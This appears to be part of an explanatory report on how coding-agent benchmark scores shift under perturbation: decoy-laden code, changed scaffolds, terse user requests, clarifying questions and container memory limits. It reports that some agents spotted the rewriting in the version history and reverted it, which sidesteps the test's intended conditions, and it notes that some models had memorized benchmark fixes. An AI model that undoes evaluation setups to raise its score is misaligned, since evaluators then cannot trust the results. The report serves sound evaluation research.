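| Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 89.1% | 1.25 points | 0.99 |
| Verified | OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.65 points | 0.98 |
| Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 76.4% | 1.88 points | 0.98 |
| Pro | OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.65 points | 0.95 |

The pass rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and six of these drops were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16, so at least some of the drops are probably real. The evidence for any single combination is weaker because Mahmud and colleagues used approximate margins of error. An exact method gives a margin of 7 to 8 points, which is wider than any drop they measured.

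The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 repair tasks account for about two-thirds of that drop, and the other 23 lost only about 2.5 points on average.

These results may not hold for harder repairs, because the researchers chose only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved. They also chose the rewrites at random, so someone who searched for the most confusing version of each program could cause more failures.

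### How agents reacted to the rewritten code

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 trajectories to see how the rewrites affected the agents. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 searched a project for a term from the bug report and was misled by several decoys. In another, Kimi K2.5 ran a test that failed on code containing an odd-looking split piece of text. It wrongly blamed the split for the failure, decided its own edit was fine and submitted an incorrect patch.

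Some agents noticed the rewriting and undid it. MiniMax M2.5 saw in the version history that the latest change had added the strange code, and restored the earlier version. Such a run mostly measures performance on the original code, so the average drops are probably a little too small. Agents did this so often in early trials that the researchers limited how many files could contain decoys. Leaving the original code out of the version history would prevent this more reliably.

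The rewrites also made successful repairs more expensive, which the pass rate doesn't show. On SWE-bench Verified, the average cost of a successful run rose in all eight combinations of model and scaffold, by up to 23%. The number of steps rose by at most 9.9%, so a large part of the extra cost came from reading and writing more text at each step.

*SWE-Shift* (2026) changes the workspace during a task, as a colleague might, whereas the previous experiment changed the code before the agent started. It saves the agent's state, then continues once with the workspace unchanged and once with an update the agent can recover from. Across 17 coding agents, runs that succeeded in the unchanged workspace often failed after the update. SWE-Shift also requires the agent to preserve valid earlier work and rely on evidence that is still current, so some runs it counts as failures would pass the original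 tests.

### Different scaffolds, different rankings

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B had the smallest drop of the four models in mini-SWE-agent (0.2 points) and the largest in OpenCode (5.2 points). On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop in mini-SWE-agent and the smallest in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, scaffold and tasks, so a company can't assume that a model that is robust in one scaffold will be as robust in another.

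Some of the reshuffling is probably due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, each drop is the difference between two sets of 560 runs, so its standard error is up to about 2 points. Many of the drops are no larger than that, so the models' order would probably change somewhat even if the experiment were repeated in the same scaffold. The reversals for Qwen and Claude are the best evidence that the scaffold matters.

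Scaffolds can also affect models unequally when the code is unperturbed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave four newer models 58 series of programming requests, and each model attempted each series once in each scaffold.

| Model | Completed in mini-SWE-agent | Completed in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 28 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 22 |

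Only GLM-5.3-Flash's loss is too large to be plausibly due to chance. It also broke existing features more often in each of the other three scaffolds tested, including OpenHands, than in mini-SWE-agent. It tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in mini-SWE-agent, but in OpenHands it completed ten fewer series.

Changing the scaffold can change a model's score by more than the largest drop from rewriting. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 72.7% in its developer's scaffold, a difference of 7.8 points.

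### Bug reports as users would write them

The issues in SWE-bench Verified are mostly careful reports to a project's maintainers, but people tend to write less when they ask a coding assistant for help. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests to assistants with the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It found that 88% of the real requests gave only the problem, sometimes with minor details such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. Casual language was used in 87% of the real requests, while 94% of the benchmark issues were written formally.

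Kim and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 turn 381 benchmark tasks into requests of this kind. The model sorted the sentences of each issue by the information they gave and rewrote them in a casual style, leaving code, error messages and file names unchanged. The researchers kept only the problem statement, plus minor details in about a quarter of the tasks. The hidden tests stayed the same.

Seven models attempted each version three times in mini-SWE-agent. Their pass rates fell by 6.4 points on average, with drops ranging from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On average, the models kept about 86% of their original performance. Pass rates fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on requests for new features.

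To find the cause, Kim and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from 192 bug reports. The table gives the average pass rate of the four models they used for this test.

| Version of the bug report | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% |
| Same information, casual style | 56.2% |
| Also without minor details | 54.5% |
| Also without the user's software versions and system | 55.2% |
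| Also without steps to reproduce the bug | 54.4% |
| Also without the desired behavior | 46.4% |

The casual style made almost no difference. Removing the next three kinds of information lowered scores by less than two points in total, but removing the description of the desired behavior lowered them by eight. That eight-point drop was significant for all four models.

An earlier benchmark, *Saving SWE-Bench*, also turned issues into requests like those of real users. But it changed several properties at once, as Kim and colleagues point out, so we can't tell whether a drop in scores comes from the style or the missing information.

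### Fragility, missing information or lost contamination

In the table, agents scored nearly the same when given the same information in casual language. This is strong evidence that changes of style don't easily confuse them, and so don't explain the lower score on short requests. This result seems to conflict with the large losses from rewording on GAIA, but Rabanser and colleagues did little to check whether their rewordings kept every detail. Kim and colleagues had human reviewers assess samples and a language model check every task, and they removed 22 tasks that failed.

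Missing information explains the results better. Suppose a librarian writes, "The system charges $10 for a lost book. Please fix it." The right fee could be $20, the price of the book or nothing. If the code and documents don't specify the fee, the agent can only guess, and most guesses will fail the hidden tests. Such a request breaks the rule that a perturbation must leave the task solvable. In other cases, such as a program that crashes on empty input, an agent can often infer what should happen. Kim and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of task, so the 8-point loss includes some failures that no agent could have avoided.

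A third possibility is that the original wording helped models recall solutions from their training data. This probably wasn't the main cause, because the casual style changed most of the sentences without lowering scores. That was true even for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Chen and colleagues had found could recall parts of many SWE-bench Verified tasks. The file names and error messages could still have triggered some recall.

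Contamination may have made the drop smaller. A model that has memorized a fix, as OpenAI found GPT-5.2 sometimes had, can fill in the desired behavior when the user leaves it out. The same short request might lower the success rate more on a company's private code, which was not in the model's training data.

Scores may also have dropped after the code was rewritten because it no longer matched what the models remembered. Chen and colleagues disguised the code and found that models solved fewer tasks. But Mahmud and colleagues found a larger average drop on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, even though OpenAI had found much less contamination in Pro. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so lost recall may still explain part of the drop.

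All seven models tested in *RealSWE* were much weaker than the strongest available in 2026. Stronger models may be better at inferring what a user wants, but they can't recover a fact that only the user knows.

### Letting the agent ask

An agent that lacks information can ask for it if someone is there to answer. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) made the issues in SWE-bench Verified less specific and let agents question a user. Interaction improved performance by up to 74% over no interaction, a relative gain such as from 20% to about 35%. But the models had trouble distinguishing incomplete requests, where they needed to ask, from complete ones.

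The rise from 61.2% to 69.4% that Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite comes from *Ask or Assume?* (2026), which also used incomplete versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands scaffold. The score was 61.2% when a single agent did all the work, and 69.4% when one agent detected missing information and another wrote the code.

The percentages correspond to 306 and 347 tasks out of 500, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment compares two scaffolds, so some of the gain may come from dividing the work rather than from asking questions. The higher score was about the same as that of agents with the full issue, which supports the view that missing information causes most of the loss on vague requests.

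Allowing questions also makes the test multi-turn, so the benchmark needs a simulated user. That user may leave out a requirement, as the simulated developer in SWE-INTERACT sometimes did, or could give away the solution if it has seen the reference patch. The score then depends on the agent's programming, its questions and the quality of the answers. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which has agents build new software for a simulated client, scores clarifying the requirements and the finished program separately, so a tester can see which went wrong.

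Most commercial coding agents can ask questions, but *HiL-Bench* reports that they rarely do so at the right time. Scale AI found that agents asked more readily in the Codex scaffold than in Claude Code, and that an instruction that improved results in one scaffold could make them worse in another.

### How much memory the machine has

The computer that runs the tasks can also change a score. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's scores had not matched the official leaderboard, and container problems were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail.

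The cause was how strictly the system enforced the recommendations. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit, above which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so if a task's recommendation was 2 gigabytes, a program that briefly needed 2.1 could end the attempt. The official leaderboard used a system that allowed programs to exceed the recommendation briefly.

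Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all. It reports these results for three of them:

| Resource limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | About +2 points |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score rose by only about two points, which could be due to chance. Most of the attempts that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway.

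Above that level, the extra resources began to make the tasks easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost four points. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents using memory-intensive methods, such as installing large packages or running heavy tests. The change is probably gradual, so the factor of three is only a rough boundary, and it may differ on other benchmarks.

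One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a model of how several uncertain quantities depend on each other. Some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the installation uses up the container's memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which takes much less memory. The task is still solvable under the tight limit, so the limit is a fair change, but it favors models that happen to start with the method that uses less memory.

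If a task can't be done with few resources, a tight resource limit makes it impossible, and failing it is not evidence against the agent. Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to avoid such limits in version 4.0.

Memory mattered less on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. A smaller effect makes sense because small repairs to Python code need few resources. Anthropic gives no significance test, and chance may account for part of the difference.

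The six-point range on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is larger than many gaps between leading models. Anthropic advises being skeptical of leads under three points unless the testers have published and matched their computing resources. It also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but it did not measure this.

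### Few other tests on Terminal-Bench

No other published study appears to have deliberately perturbed Terminal-Bench. In the closest equivalent, changes on the internet accidentally disrupted nine tasks in version 2.0. Those tasks had become unreliable, so failures on them are weak evidence of how well agents adapt.

Terminal-Bench suits such experiments because its tests check only the final state. In the Windows XP task, a tester could move the installation disc to another folder and give the new location in the instruction, or install an older version of the program that runs the virtual machine. The tester could then rerun the reference solution, with its file paths updated, to check whether the task was still solvable.

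Testing a perturbation is expensive. A full run of version 4.0 with GPT-6 Astra costs about $3,300, and a tester needs at least one run before the perturbation and one after. The small number of tasks also makes an effect hard to detect. If a perturbation changed the results of 10 of the 66 tasks in version 4.1, at least nine of the 10 would have to go from pass to fail before the tester could rule out chance.
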